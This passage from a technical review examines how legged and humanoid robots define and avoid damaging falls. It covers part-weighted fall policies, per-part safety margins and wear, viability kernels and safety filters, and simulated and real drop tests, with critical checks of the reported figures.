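The team compared five responses over more than 5,000 simulated falls, with starting speeds of up to 4 m/s. Each force is the peak force in a fall, averaged across falls, and the torque ratio is the highest ratio of a joint's torque to its maximum capacity.

| Response | Contact with a protected part | Peak contact force | Peak joint reaction force | Peak torque ratio |
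| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep walking | 99% | 4,036 N | 4,096 N | 12.45 |
| Hold the standing pose | 82% | 3,132 N | 3,064 N | 6.44 |
| Damping mode | 56% | 3,138 N | 2,844 N | 5.73 |
| SafeFall, first training stage | 43% | 2,768 N | 2,360 N | 7.09 |
| SafeFall, both stages | 0.7% | 1,279 N | 1,361 N | 2.47 |

The finished policy pulls in the robot's legs so that the lower body lands first, and it sometimes twists the waist by 180 degrees, which no human could do. Its peak contact force was 68.3% lower than with the walking policy still running and 59% lower than with damping mode, a more realistic alternative. Individual falls varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1,008 N around the average of 1,279 N.

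Even with the weight of 1,000, the policy from the first training stage hit a protected part in 43% of falls. That stage used simplified body shapes and started the robot in random poses close to its standing pose. The second stage used the full body shapes and started from states that the detector had flagged in the simulated falls, and the figure dropped to 0.7%. The team didn't train a version with equal weights for every part, so the results don't show how much of the protection came from the weights.

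The team argues that the torque ratio of 2.47 is tolerable because actuators can often take brief peaks of three to five times their rated continuous torque. This argument works only if the ratio is relative to continuous torque, but the team defines it relative to maximum capacity. For the Harmonic Drive gear described earlier, the rated torque is 47 N·m and the limit for a rare collision is 184 N·m, about 3.9 times as much. A load of 2.47 times the rated torque would be 116 N·m, which the gear could take in a rare fall. A load of 2.47 times the collision limit would be 454 N·m, which could well break it.

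### The hardware test

The team also made a real G1 fall by pushing it, walking it off a 30 cm platform and tripping it with a rope as it ran at 3 m/s. The robot braced with its elbows and flipped its hands up out of the way, much as it had in simulation. Using motion capture, the team measured a peak impulse of 286.1 N·s over 100 ms, 22.1% lower than the 367.1 N·s in damping mode.

This doesn't confirm the 68.3% reduction in simulation, which is for contact force relative to the walking policy. Impulse and peak force can change independently, as the 5 ms and 50 ms stops showed. The closest simulated figure is an impulse of 180.7 N·s, 18% lower than the 220.4 N·s in damping mode. That reduction is similar, but the simulated impulse covers a single time step instead of 100 ms.

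The impulse figures are also hard to reconcile with physics. The simulated controller ran 200 times a second, so a time step was presumably no longer than 5 ms. An impulse of 180.7 N·s in 5 ms would require an average force of about 36,000 N, yet the peak contact force averaged 1,279 N. The real robot's figure of 286.1 N·s would change the speed of a 35 kg G1 by about 8 m/s, roughly the speed it would reach by falling 3.4 m. Both figures probably measure something other than the change in the whole robot's momentum, so the percentages are more useful than the absolute values.

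*SafeFall* works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. A robot falling down a staircase can land on its head even if it makes the movement that would protect it on a level floor. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) addresses this problem with a vision-based policy trained on varied terrain.

### Letting the user choose the sensitive parts

In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) let a user mark a robot's sensitive parts and choose the pose it ends up in after a fall. They work at Disney Research, where making a fall look deliberate has some value in itself. An engineer might instead choose a pose from which the robot can easily stand up.

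Their robot has two legs, weighs 16.2 kg and is 0.84 m tall. In earlier experiments its head had suffered the most damage, followed by its shoulders and elbows, so they set the penalty weights at 4 for the head, 3 for the shoulders, 2 for the elbows and 1 for the pelvis and legs. Each part's force is multiplied by its weight, and the penalty is proportional to the square of the result. One newton on the head therefore adds the same penalty as 4 N on the pelvis, whereas SafeFall's ratio between head and torso is 2,000 to 1. This policy can allow a light touch on the head if that makes the landing softer elsewhere.

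The user has to set the weights before training but can choose the final pose each time the policy runs. To allow this choice, Strauch and colleagues trained the policy on 24,000 resting poses, which they generated by dropping simulated robots with locked joints from 4 cm. The reward for reaching the pose starts at zero and grows during the fall, so the policy learns to soften the impact first. The two aims still conflict. When the team increased the penalty on contact forces, the robot landed more softly but matched the requested pose less closely.

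They also tested the effect of the weights directly by treating the battery pack on the robot's back as a separate part and training two policies, one with a battery weight of 5 and one with a battery weight of 1. Every other part had a weight of 1 in both.

| | Battery weight 1 | Battery weight 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median force on the battery | 36 N | 0 N |
| Force exceeded in 5% of falls | 3,322 N | 811 N |
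| Average joint error in the final pose | 18° | 24° |

This is better evidence for part weights than SafeFall's results, because only the weight changed. With the higher weight, the battery made no contact in at least half of the falls, and the force on it in the worst falls dropped by about three-quarters. But one fall in twenty still put more than 811 N on the battery, which might be enough to damage it.

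Strauch and colleagues tried ten final poses on the real robot, pushing it over with a stick. The same robot survived all the falls without noticeable damage. They didn't drop an unprotected robot for comparison, so it isn't clear how many of these falls would have broken something without the protection. The policy also relied partly on motion capture to track the robot's state, and there was no fall detector to start it.

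### Disagreement about what is fragile

The weights are judgements, and teams can disagree about the same robot. SafeFall's map of the G1 rates the torso among the least vulnerable parts, and in a sideways fall the robot turns to land on it. Shi and colleagues, who also used a G1, class the torso as critical along with the head and pelvis, because the head and torso contain fragile, expensive devices. Their policy braces with the arms, which puts more of the force on the wrists, right next to the hands that SafeFall protects with a weight of 1,000. The G1 in *FAITH* also protects its head and hands when a strong push makes it fall.

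Both maps of the G1 could be partly right. The torso's shell may survive a heavy landing that damages the computer inside by stopping it too suddenly. The shell would then need a limit on pressure and the computer would need one on acceleration, and a single weight for the torso can't represent both limits.

Replacement cost is also a questionable basis for the weights. Shi and colleagues point out that a commercial robot has to stop working whichever part breaks. A cheap wrist joint can take it out of service just as an expensive lidar can. If the price of a lidar halves, the weight assigned to it might reasonably change, but the force needed to break it would not.

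### From weights to a margin for each part

Weights also don't set a boundary between safe and unsafe states. A policy can train on a weighted score without one, but a definition of unsafe states needs it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) applies the normalised margin to a robot touching a person, with the largest contact force allowed in that context as the limit. Industrial standards already set separate limits for different regions of the human body, and engineers can do the same for different regions of a robot's body.

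Suppose tests show that the head fails at 200 N above its own weight and the torso at 3,000 N (both limits are invented). Here are three falls in which only one part touches the floor.

| Fall | Force above own weight | SafeFall contact score | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head taps the floor | 150 N | 195,000 | 0.25 |
| Head hits the floor | 300 N | 390,000 | −0.50 |
| Torso lands hard | 3,600 N | 2,340 | −0.20 |

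The head tap breaks nothing but scores 83 times as badly as the hard torso landing, which causes damage. So no threshold on the score can separate the harmless fall from the two damaging ones, but a threshold of zero on the margins does.

Calculating the limits from the weights gives only a guess, because it assumes that a part with twice the weight can take half the force. With a torso limit of 3,000 N, SafeFall's weights would give the head a limit of 1.5 N, so almost any touch would count as unsafe. Strauch and colleagues' weights would give a more believable head limit of 750 N for a pelvis limit of 3,000 N, probably because their weights came from observed damage.

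It seems better to give each part its own measure and its own evidence:

- for a lidar, peak acceleration, with a limit from its shock rating
- for a hand, contact force and finger torque, with limits from bench tests or specifications
- for a torso shell, pressure, with a limit from material tests
- for a camera lens that should touch nothing, the distance to the nearest surface

The robot's overall margin is then the smallest of these. Replacement cost can still affect how much reserve to keep. An engineer might halve the limit for an expensive hand and use the full limit for a cheap cover. A shock rating already contains some reserve, because it describes a test the sensor passed, not the point at which it broke.

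A robot can't measure most of these loads until the damage is done, so it would have to predict the margins. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest estimating the minimum margin cautiously, so that the true minimum falls below the estimate in only a small, stated share of validation trials. The robot should act only if the estimate is positive, and otherwise switch to a fallback prepared in advance.

### Small knocks that add up

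SafeFall and *Robot Crash Course* both score each fall as though the robot were new. In Wang and colleagues' work, however, repeated drops wore out unpadded joints. Repeated shocks can also damage sensors, so a shock rating includes the number of shocks as well as their size. Ouster's *Putting the OS1 Through a Battery of Reliability Tests* describes tests that simulate potholes at 25 times gravity, slamming doors at 40 and collisions at 100, each with hundreds or thousands of shocks.

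Engineers often estimate this kind of wear with Miner's rule. If a part survives N impacts of a given size, each one uses up 1/N of its life, and the fractions add up across impacts of different sizes. The wear margin is

1 − (n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …)

where n₁ is the number of impacts of the first size so far and N₁ is the number of that size the part can survive. If an unpadded joint lasts for 20 drops, its wear margin is 0.25 after 15 of them. Adding this to the list of margins means that the robot's state has to include a record of what has already happened to each part. The rule is only approximate, partly because it ignores the order of the impacts.

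DamageSim, a simulation tool in *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), keeps a similar record. It gives every part a health value that drops with each load above a threshold, and the robot's overall health is the lowest of these values. Users set the thresholds by hand. Loads below them don't reduce health, so the tool would still not account for wear from many small knocks.

A policy could also use such a record to decide how to fall. Strauch and colleagues propose training policies whose weights a user can change while the robot is in service, so that the robot protects a part more as that part nears the end of its life. With fixed weights, a robot whose left shoulder has taken 15 hard falls will land on it as readily as on the right one.

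## When is it already too late to avoid damage?

Choosing which part of a robot lands first matters only once a fall is unavoidable, and a fall can become unavoidable while the robot is still upright. The humanoid from the capture-point example, moving forward at 0.5 m/s, must step to stay up. If a cable has snagged its foot, it will almost certainly fall. Yet for a moment its torso is vertical, its trunk is at normal height and only its feet touch the floor, so its tilt, height and contact all still count as safe.

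*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a car approaching a curb. A car that has reached the curb is in an unsafe state. A car a kilometre away is safe, because the driver has many ways to avoid the curb. A car one metre away at 80 km/h hasn't hit anything yet, but it is in an irrecoverable state, because even braking at 8 m/s² it would need about 31 metres to stop. People decide which states are unsafe, and that choice, together with how the machine moves, determines which states are irrecoverable.

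### A cart near the end of its track

Suppose a cart on a straight track must stay within 1 m of the origin, so that its safety margin in metres is g(x) = 1 − |position|. Its motor can change its speed by at most 1 m/s every second. If the cart is moving outward, the best it can do is brake fully, and it then stops at

position + speed² / (2 × maximum acceleration)

With its brakes fully on, a cart at 0.6 m moving at 0.8 m/s stops at 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 m, inside the 1.0 m limit. At 1.0 m/s, it would stop at 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10 m, so it is already certain to leave the safe part of the track and crosses the limit about 0.55 seconds later. The margin g(x) is 0.4 m in both cases because it doesn't account for speed. From this position, the cart can stop in time only if it is moving at no more than about 0.89 m/s.

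The table shows what moves that line. In every row the cart starts at 0.6 m.

| Change | Braking available | Stopping point from 0.8 m/s | Stopping point from 1.0 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 m/s² | 0.92 m | 1.10 m |
| Stronger motor | 1.5 m/s² | 0.81 m | 0.93 m |
| Load that doubles the cart's mass | 0.5 m/s² | 1.24 m | 1.60 m |
| Gusts that push outward by up to 0.3 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² at worst | 1.06 m | 1.31 m |
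| New reward | 1.0 m/s² | 0.92 m | 1.10 m |

The motor is part of the body, and engineers would list the load and the gusts in the operational design domain. Which states are irrecoverable depends on all three, but not on the reward. A large reward for reaching 0.95 m might make a learning cart drive faster, but it wouldn't help the cart stop.

Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, call the states on the good side of this line the *maximal safe set*. It contains every state from which some policy can keep the robot out of the unsafe set forever, whatever happens within the operational design domain. This standard is strict because it covers the worst case. A cart at 0.6 m and 0.8 m/s is outside the maximal safe set on a gusty track, even though it still stops at 0.92 m if no gust comes. When the domain includes disturbances, no policy can guarantee the robot's safety from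 a state outside the set, but the robot may still stay safe by luck.

### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics comes from viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin pioneered to describe systems that never settle down, such as economies and evolving species. Viability theory is concerned only with whether a system can avoid a set of failures, while most control theory is about whether it converges to a resting state or regular cycle. *Viability in State-Action Space* (Heim, 2019) applied the theory to legged robots, which stumble and change pace too often for convergence to describe staying upright well. The maximal safe set is called the *viability kernel*, and a system that leaves it is, in Heim's words, "doomed to enter the failure set within finite time".

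Heim points out that viability makes no assumptions about the control policy or the task, so engineers can use it to evaluate a robot's body before writing a controller. Heim used simple spring-and-mass models of running to measure how much room for error a leg design leaves to every policy that avoids falling. In both cases studied, a leg whose effective stiffness varied as it compressed left more room for error.

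This generality makes the kernel computationally demanding to find. A common shortcut is to look for states from which the robot can reach a condition known to be safe, such as standing still. These states always lie inside the viability kernel, because a robot that can reach a safe condition and stay there can avoid failure. Capture regions, which extend the capture point to several steps, work this way. According to Heim, they are usually easier to compute than the kernel and nearly as large.

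### The safety value function

The *safety value* V(x) can replace the yes-or-no question of whether a state is recoverable with a number. It is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from state x onwards, if it acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. For the cart without gusts, V is 0.08 m at 0.8 m/s and −0.10 m at 1.0 m/s, although the current margin g is 0.4 m in both states. A state is irrecoverable when g(x) is zero or more and V(x) is negative.

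V obeys a recursion:

V(x) = min{ g(x), maxₐ min_d V(f(x, a, d)) }

Here a is the robot's action, d is the disturbance, and f gives the next state. The value of a state is the smaller of its current margin and the value of the next state, assuming the best action and the worst disturbance. The disturbance comes second in the formula, so it can depend on the action the robot has chosen, which makes the test stricter.

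A program can compute V by setting it equal to g everywhere and then applying the recursion repeatedly. Each pass accounts for one more future step. The cart has two state variables, so a grid with 100 values of each has only 10,000 points. A four-legged robot has 36 variables, and even ten values of each would give 10³⁶ points. Nguyen and colleagues put the practical limit of such methods at five or six variables, so researchers train neural networks to estimate V for legged robots.

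Training usually requires a small change to the recursion. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, train their network towards a blend of the current margin and the recursion, roughly

(1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), V(next state) }

where γ is a discount factor just below 1. This makes learning more stable, but it also makes doomed states look better than they are. If the margin is 0.4 and the next state's value is −0.1, the true value is −0.1. With γ at 0.9 the blend gives −0.05, and with γ at 0.7 it gives +0.05, which would label an irrecoverable state as safe. The error disappears as γ approaches 1.

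### Playing out a future before each action

Nguyen and colleagues built a safety filter that simulates what would happen next, and tested it on two real four-legged robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2. They define failure as contact between the ground and any part except the feet. For training they turned this into heights. The margin is the smaller of

- the height of the lowest corner of a box drawn tightly around the torso, minus 0.1 m
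- the height of the lowest knee, minus 0.05 m

A robot whose torso is 8 cm above the floor counts as unsafe even before impact, so this definition gives more warning than one based on contact force. It also doesn't depend on where the robot is going. The operational design domain is limited to flat ground and pushes or pulls of up to 50 N anywhere on the torso.

Two policies train against each other in simulation. One tries to bring the robot safely into a stable stance, with its torso lowered, its feet on the ground and almost no movement. The other, an adversary, chooses where and how hard to push the torso. A simple controller can hold the stance once the robot is in it, so reaching it is evidence that the robot can stay safe indefinitely.

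On the robot, the filter repeats a short procedure about 3.5 times a second:

1. It takes the robot's current state and the action that the task policy proposes.
2. It simulates that action, then lets the protective policy take over while the adversary attacks.
3. It continues for up to 3 simulated seconds.
4. If the simulated robot reaches the stable stance without failing, the task policy keeps control. Otherwise the protective policy takes over on the real robot.

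Nguyen and colleagues argue that a simulated fall proves the alarm was justified, because it shows a specific sequence of pushes, within the stated limits, that would bring the robot down. This is an advantage over a neural network that only outputs a low number. But the proof depends on the simulator being accurate, and it applies only to the protective policy that was tested. A more skilful policy might have saved the robot, so the state may be recoverable. If the robot stays upright in simulation, that proves less, because the learned adversary may have missed the worst push.

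In the physical tests, the team pulled on the robots with a rope as the robots walked to a goal. The team also sent the S40 over a 15-degree incline and two foam mounds up to 15 cm high, which the filter had not trained for. The comparison filter used the trained network's safety estimate directly, without simulation.

| Test | Gameplay filter | Network estimate only | No filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
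| S40, pulled: runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| S40: pulls withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| S40: lowest peak force in a failed run | 52.7 N | 40.0 N | 41.4 N |
| S40, uneven ground: runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| S40, uneven ground: average time to goal | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |
| Go2, pulled: runs without a fall | 8 of 10 | n/a | 0 of 10 |
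| Go2: lowest peak force in a failed run | 104.4 N | n/a | 15.3 N |

With the gameplay filter, neither robot fell in any run where the force stayed within 50 N. People pulled the rope by hand, so conditions varied between runs, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences. The unfiltered policy was a simple hand-written gait. With its factory controller, the Go2 survived 7 of 10 runs, only one fewer than the filtered robot. On the uneven ground, the filtered S40 took about two and a half times as long to reach the goal as the unfiltered robot did in the runs where it didn't fall.

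In a harsher simulated test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary specifically to defeat the finished filter, within the same limits on force. The robot stayed safe in 3% of 1,000 games, compared with 84% to 89% against random pushes. Unrecoverable starting states can't be the main reason, though they may explain some of the failures, because the same starting states gave much better results against random pushes. The filter evidently treats some states as recoverable when they are not under the worst pushes it is supposed to handle. Nguyen and colleagues say that the method should not be in sole charge of a system where failure would be catastrophic.

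Training against an adversary still seems worthwhile, because a random push is unlikely to hit the worst spot at the worst moment. On the S40, a protective policy trained only on random pushes failed at 43 to 72 N, depending on direction, while the one trained against an adversary withstood at least 100 N from every direction tested.

### Predicting a fall half a second ahead

Simulating three seconds of the future several times a second takes a good simulator and a fast computer. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, instead train a network to predict only whether the robot will still be upright after a fixed number of time steps. They chose 25 steps, or half a second, for a simulated Unitree Go2.

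The labels come from the robot's practice runs. A state is labelled unsafe if the run ends in failure within the next 25 steps, and safe otherwise. A failure counts for less the further off it is, because the robot might have avoided it. With the team's discount of 0.95 per step, a state 20 steps before a fall has about a third of the weight of one at the moment of falling. Five networks learn the same task separately, and the final estimate gives more weight to those that rate the state as less safe.

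The filter then makes the smallest change to the proposed action that should keep the predicted safety from dropping too fast. It doesn't hand control to another policy. The correction gets smaller as the five networks' predictions differ more. This avoids large corrections based on an uncertain estimate, but it also weakens the filter in unfamiliar situations, where it may be needed most.

Ju and colleagues compared their predictor with a version of SafeFall's fall detector that they trained for the same simulated robot. The error rates cover the last five steps of each run.

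| | Warning before failure | Unsafe runs missed | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New predictor, flat ground | 0.60 s | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| SafeFall's method, flat ground | 0.24 s | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| New predictor, uneven ground | 0.50 s | 17.6% | 6.1% |
| SafeFall's method, uneven ground | 0.34 s | 24.8% | 1.3% |

The new predictor gives more warning and misses fewer falls, but it raises nearly five times as many false alarms. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper also reports an accuracy of about 62% for both methods on flat ground, and error rates like these would normally imply more than 80%.

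The complete system handled disturbances better than both ordinary training with varied simulator settings and a learned filter that looks only one step ahead. Ju and colleagues ran all the tests in simulation, adding random errors to the robot's actions and suddenly changing the speed of its trunk and joints. All the methods failed more often as the disturbances became more frequent, but the complete system kept the highest success rate throughout the trunk-and-joint tests. The gap was widest on uneven ground, which was not part of the predictor's training. The ordinary policy's success rate collapsed under action errors even when they were rare.

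A fixed horizon makes the label differ from the safety value in two ways. A cart that will hit its limit in 0.6 seconds whatever it does counts as safe, because the failure lies beyond the horizon. And if a robot falls 0.4 seconds after a state, that state counts as unsafe even if a better policy would have prevented the fall.

### Handing over to a recovery policy while learning

A robot that learns by trial and error constantly reaches the limits of its abilities, so late intervention does the most damage during learning. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) puts a separate recovery policy in charge whenever the robot's height and tilt leave a hand-set region. The recovery policy returns the robot to an upright stance and then gives back control. The region starts small and grows as the robot learns. The recovery policy is trained beforehand only to stand and stabilise,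 so it does not depend on the robot's task.

Learning from a mixture of the learner's actions and the recovery policy's is difficult because, if the algorithm treats them all as the learner's own, it gives the learner credit and blame for things it didn't do. SafeExplorer updates the learner's choices only from steps when the learner was in control. It also trains the learner to imitate the recovery policy, but only from successful rescues.

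Daneshmand and colleagues counted falls during training for three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a plane; Ant, a four-legged robot; and the Unitree Go1.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls with ordinary PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls with SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Reduction | 255 times | 43 times | 21 times |
| Reduction if falls in recovery training count | 21.3 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |

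The last row is the fairer figure for anyone who has to train the recovery policy from scratch, although that training is shared across all the tasks that reuse the policy. Even the better figures are far from practical on hardware, since few laboratories would accept dropping a Go1 830 times.

For Ant, a simulated robot, the estimate of which states were recoverable was wrong. Its recovery policy was weak, and 8.7% of interventions ended in a fall, so the hand-set region included states near its edge from which the policy couldn't always rescue the robot. Two older ways of learning with the same recovery policy produced about 52,000 and 55,000 falls, more than having no recovery policy. SafeExplorer did much better, apparently because the robot learned from successful rescues how to avoid needing them. When evaluated after training with the recovery policy switched off, the SafeExplorer-trained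 robot fell 90 times, compared with 939 for the ordinary policy. But on a simulated two-legged walker, sufficiently bad recovery policies caused about three times as many falls as ordinary training. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before relying on it.

### Timid filters and late filters

An estimated boundary can be too permissive or too strict. Suppose the cart's brakes can manage only 1 m/s², but its filter is set for 1.25 m/s². The filter will allow a speed of 1.0 m/s at 0.6 m, from which the cart would stop exactly at the limit if the setting were correct. Instead, the cart will overshoot by 10 cm, because the filter intervenes too late for any action to prevent it. If the filter is set for 0.8 m/s², it intervenes at 0.8 m/s at the same position, although the cart could have stopped from 0.89 m/s, so the cart is slower than it needs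 to be.

The same two errors appear when a filter doesn't look far enough ahead. Nguyen and colleagues shortened their simulated future from 3 seconds to 0.1. When the filter required the robot to reach a stable stance in that time, the robot never failed, but the filter intervened far more often because few movements end in a stable stance so quickly. When the filter required only that the robot not fall in that time, it allowed almost anything, and the robot failed more often than with no filter.

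A learned predictor can do worse when it looks further ahead. Ju and colleagues found that a horizon of 50 steps (one second) generally did worse than 25 under strong disturbances. Events that far ahead are harder to predict, and the network tended to become overcautious on unfamiliar ground. They also found that using the standard simulator to predict the next state, as a second version of their filter did, could cause needless alarms. In one run on uneven ground, this filter's safety estimate dropped to about 0.5 while the value computed from what happened stayed close to 1, and the filter corrected actions that were fine.

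Engineers can choose to err toward treating safe states as irrecoverable rather than the reverse. Sue and colleagues train a network whose output should in theory be positive for safe states and negative for irrecoverable ones, then raise the threshold above zero to allow for errors. For a simulated car steering around a forbidden circle, a threshold of about 67 eliminated violations, and the car collected more reward than with any other violation-free method. That threshold is specific to this system, so each new robot needs its own tuning.

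Nguyen and colleagues argue that it is better to approach the boundary from the safe side. This seems right for a filter that prevents falls, because a false alarm wastes a little time, while a missed one may break a hip joint. A false alarm is more harmful when a component responds by making the robot fall carefully, because it causes a fall that would not have happened. This probably explains much of the difference between the two detectors that Ju and colleagues compared. SafeFall's method waits until a fall is nearly certain because its purpose is to reduce the harm from falls that can no longer be prevented, while a filter needs to act when the robot can still recover.

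### How one policy's falls bring the task back in

The exact safety value takes a maximum over all the robot's actions, so it depends on the robot's body and not on its task. A network trained on recorded falls learns only what happened under the policy that was controlling the robot, not what the best actions could have achieved.

A humanoid leaning sharply to its left could avoid falling by crossing its right foot over its left, but a policy trained only to walk straight ahead may never have learned that step. If it hasn't, every recorded lean of this kind ends in a fall, and a network trained on those recordings learns that the lean is irrecoverable. A filter using that network would keep stopping a policy trained to sidestep around boxes, even though that policy could recover easily.

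The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A skilful walking policy may recover from nearly every stumble, so the network learns to classify those states as safe. A less skilful policy may then fall from the same states without any warning from the network.

Ju and colleagues' method can have both problems, because its labels come from a policy that is learning to walk at the same time. It keeps a separate store of past failures so that the network doesn't forget them as they become rare. This is sensible, but some of those failures come from an early, clumsy version of the policy, and the states before them may no longer be dangerous. The problem also occurs in practice, since SafeFall's detector needed retraining for a different gait.

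Gameplay filters depend less on the task. The protective policy is trained without task reward, and the filter simulates that policy's response from the robot's actual state, so it doesn't matter whether the task policy would have recovered. The boundary still depends on how good the protective policy is, but that policy stays the same when the task changes. Its training would have to include the unusual positions a new task might involve, such as kneeling with a load.

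Choosing where training runs start can help identify when damage is unavoidable. An engineer can start a simulated robot in a crouch, a twist or a half-completed step, then search for any action that prevents a fall. Heim found that it can even help to start some runs from states where a fall is already unavoidable, because the robot can still learn something useful as it falls, though a real robot would have to be able to survive the landing.

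## How can anyone check that the definition is right?

A humanoid that never enters its unsafe set has a policy that avoids the set, but this doesn't show that the set is defined correctly. The set may be too small. If it contains only torso tilts above 45 degrees, a policy could complete a thousand deliveries without entering it while stamping hard enough to wear out both knees. The set can also be too large. If it includes every trunk height below 0.6 m, a policy can avoid it by never picking a box up off the floor.

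Engineers have to check a definition against something outside it. They need a separate test for each of four questions, because a definition can pass one test and fail another.

| Question | Test | What counts as failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it match real damage? | Load parts until some break, and compare the breakages with the safety margins | Parts break while their margins are positive, or routinely survive when the margins are far below zero |
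| Can the robot detect the danger in time? | Compare the robot's own warnings with readings from outside instruments | The warning comes too late for the robot to act on it |
| Does it leave normal work possible? | Have a skilled operator do harmless work while the robot records alarms | The definition rules out a job or raises frequent false alarms |
| Does it hold for new tasks? | Fix the limits, then try jobs that nobody considered when writing them | Damage occurs without a warning, or false alarms become much more common |

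A limit on the temperature of a motor's windings could match real damage closely and still be useless on a robot that can't measure or estimate that temperature.

### Simulated damage

Simulators are the cheapest place to compare a definition with damage, but most of them don't model damage. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji and colleagues add it to two household simulators with a tool called DamageSim. The tool starts every part at 100 health points and subtracts some at every time step for excessive force, temperature or contact with liquid.

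For force, DamageSim splits the contact force on a part into F∥, which points along the part's acceleration, and F⊥, which doesn't. A sudden knock is mostly F∥, while squeezing or leaning is mostly F⊥. The formulas are

load = αF∥ + βF⊥

damage per step = Λ × max(load − E, 0)

E is the load the part can take without damage, and Λ sets how fast the part loses health above that load. α and β set how much each kind of force counts. Heat damage grows with each degree outside a permitted range, and liquid damage grows with the number of simulated droplets touching the part.

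DamageSim covers damage to the robot as well as to objects, and the robot has its own settings.

| | α | β | E | Λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1.0 | 70 | 0.2 |
| Wineglass | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Laptop | 1.0 | 0.5 | 80 | 100 |

Assuming that the forces are in newtons, these settings give odd results for a falling humanoid. The 5 ms stop described earlier had an average force of 4,850 N. If that force points exactly along the acceleration, the load is 48.5 and the robot takes no damage, but if it is one degree off, its sideways component of about 85 N costs the robot nearly 13 points in a single time step. A 35 kg humanoid standing still has about 170 N on each foot, which would take a foot's health from 100 to zero in five time steps. Users can give the feet their own settings or leave them out. The values may work well enough for a household robot arm, but they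 can't serve as damage limits for a legged robot without new tests.

Balaji and colleagues chose the values by hand. They argue that this doesn't take much expertise, because users can start from the settings for a similar object and adjust them. They wanted a reasonable stand-in for unsafe contact, and they report no strength tests to support the robot's threshold of 70.

The benchmark built on DamageSim has 32 tasks based on 21 designs, with 17 tasks in one simulator and 15 in the other. Most tasks have a shortcut that reaches the goal but risks damage. In more than half of the designs, the expected damage includes harm to the robot, such as from pressing too hard on a counter while wiping it or getting too close to a fire. GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from NVIDIA, opened a microwave door in 92% of its runs, but did so without damage in only 4% of runs. The model may be rough with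 doors, or the thresholds may be too strict. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations, because its only evidence of damage is whether the thresholds were crossed.

Balaji and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, which had to put a cereal box on a shelf and pour water near a laptop. They compared a policy trained on demonstrations by people who couldn't see the health values with one trained only on demonstrations in which every object's health stayed at 95 or above. Over 20 trials each, the unsafe behaviour rate was 75% for the first policy and 15% for the second. This is good evidence that DamageSim can help a real robot treat objects more gently. But people judged safety by visible harm to objects, such as a toppled bottle or a wet laptop. Nobody checked the arm's own health value against its actual condition, or compared any health value with a measured breakage.

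### Predicting the consequences of a failure

*Failing Gracefully* compares predictions with outcomes more directly, though still in simulation. It introduces FailBench, a simulator that can inject faults such as a dead motor, a drifting sensor or a weak grip. The paper scores a robot's movement by what would happen if something failed at each moment. For each nearby object, it multiplies the probability of a harmful contact by a severity, then adds up the results.

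The experiment covers only one kind of failure, an arm dropping what it carries. The estimated probability depends on how much the carried object overlaps with things below it, seen from above. The researchers set severity by hand, at 10 for some objects on the table and 2 for others. They scored four paths for the arm, then simulated each one 60 times with a 25% chance of a drop, which gives about 15 drops per path.

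| Path | Predicted cost | Simulated cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The score correctly identified the best and worst paths, but it rated path 1 as slightly safer than path 3 when path 1 was about eight times worse. Chance may explain some of this error, since there were so few drops. The comparison can't show whether the severities are right, because no real object broke. FailBench scores harm to the robot's surroundings, so it would need a different severity scale to test a definition of damage to the robot. The procedure is still worth copying, because the researchers made a numerical prediction for each path that the simulated failures could contradict.

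### Breaking real robots

The most direct evidence comes from breaking real parts. *Design of Q8bot* (2025) describes tests in which a four-legged robot weighing roughly 220 g was dropped onto a hardwood floor from increasing heights and in five orientations.

| Drop | Lands on its top or side, or tumbles | Lands on its bottom or front |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 cm, motors on | Survives | Survives |
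| 75 cm, motors on | Survives | Gearbox fails |
| 75 cm, motors off | Survives | Survives |
| 100 cm, motors off | Survives | Gearbox fails |

A robot dropped from 75 cm always hits the floor at about 3.8 m/s, so a limit on impact speed can't separate the drops that broke a gearbox from those that didn't. The definition would also need to include the robot's orientation and whether its motors are on. When the team examined the failed motors, the usual cause was a single small gear, which they could replace.

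This result seems to conflict with the simulated humanoid falls described earlier, in which going limp was the worst response. Both could be right. Q8bot's gearboxes failed when its legs took the impact, and unpowered legs probably give way more easily. A limp humanoid has further to fall and can't control which part hits the floor. The Q8bot table also gives only one result for each combination, so chance may have played a part.

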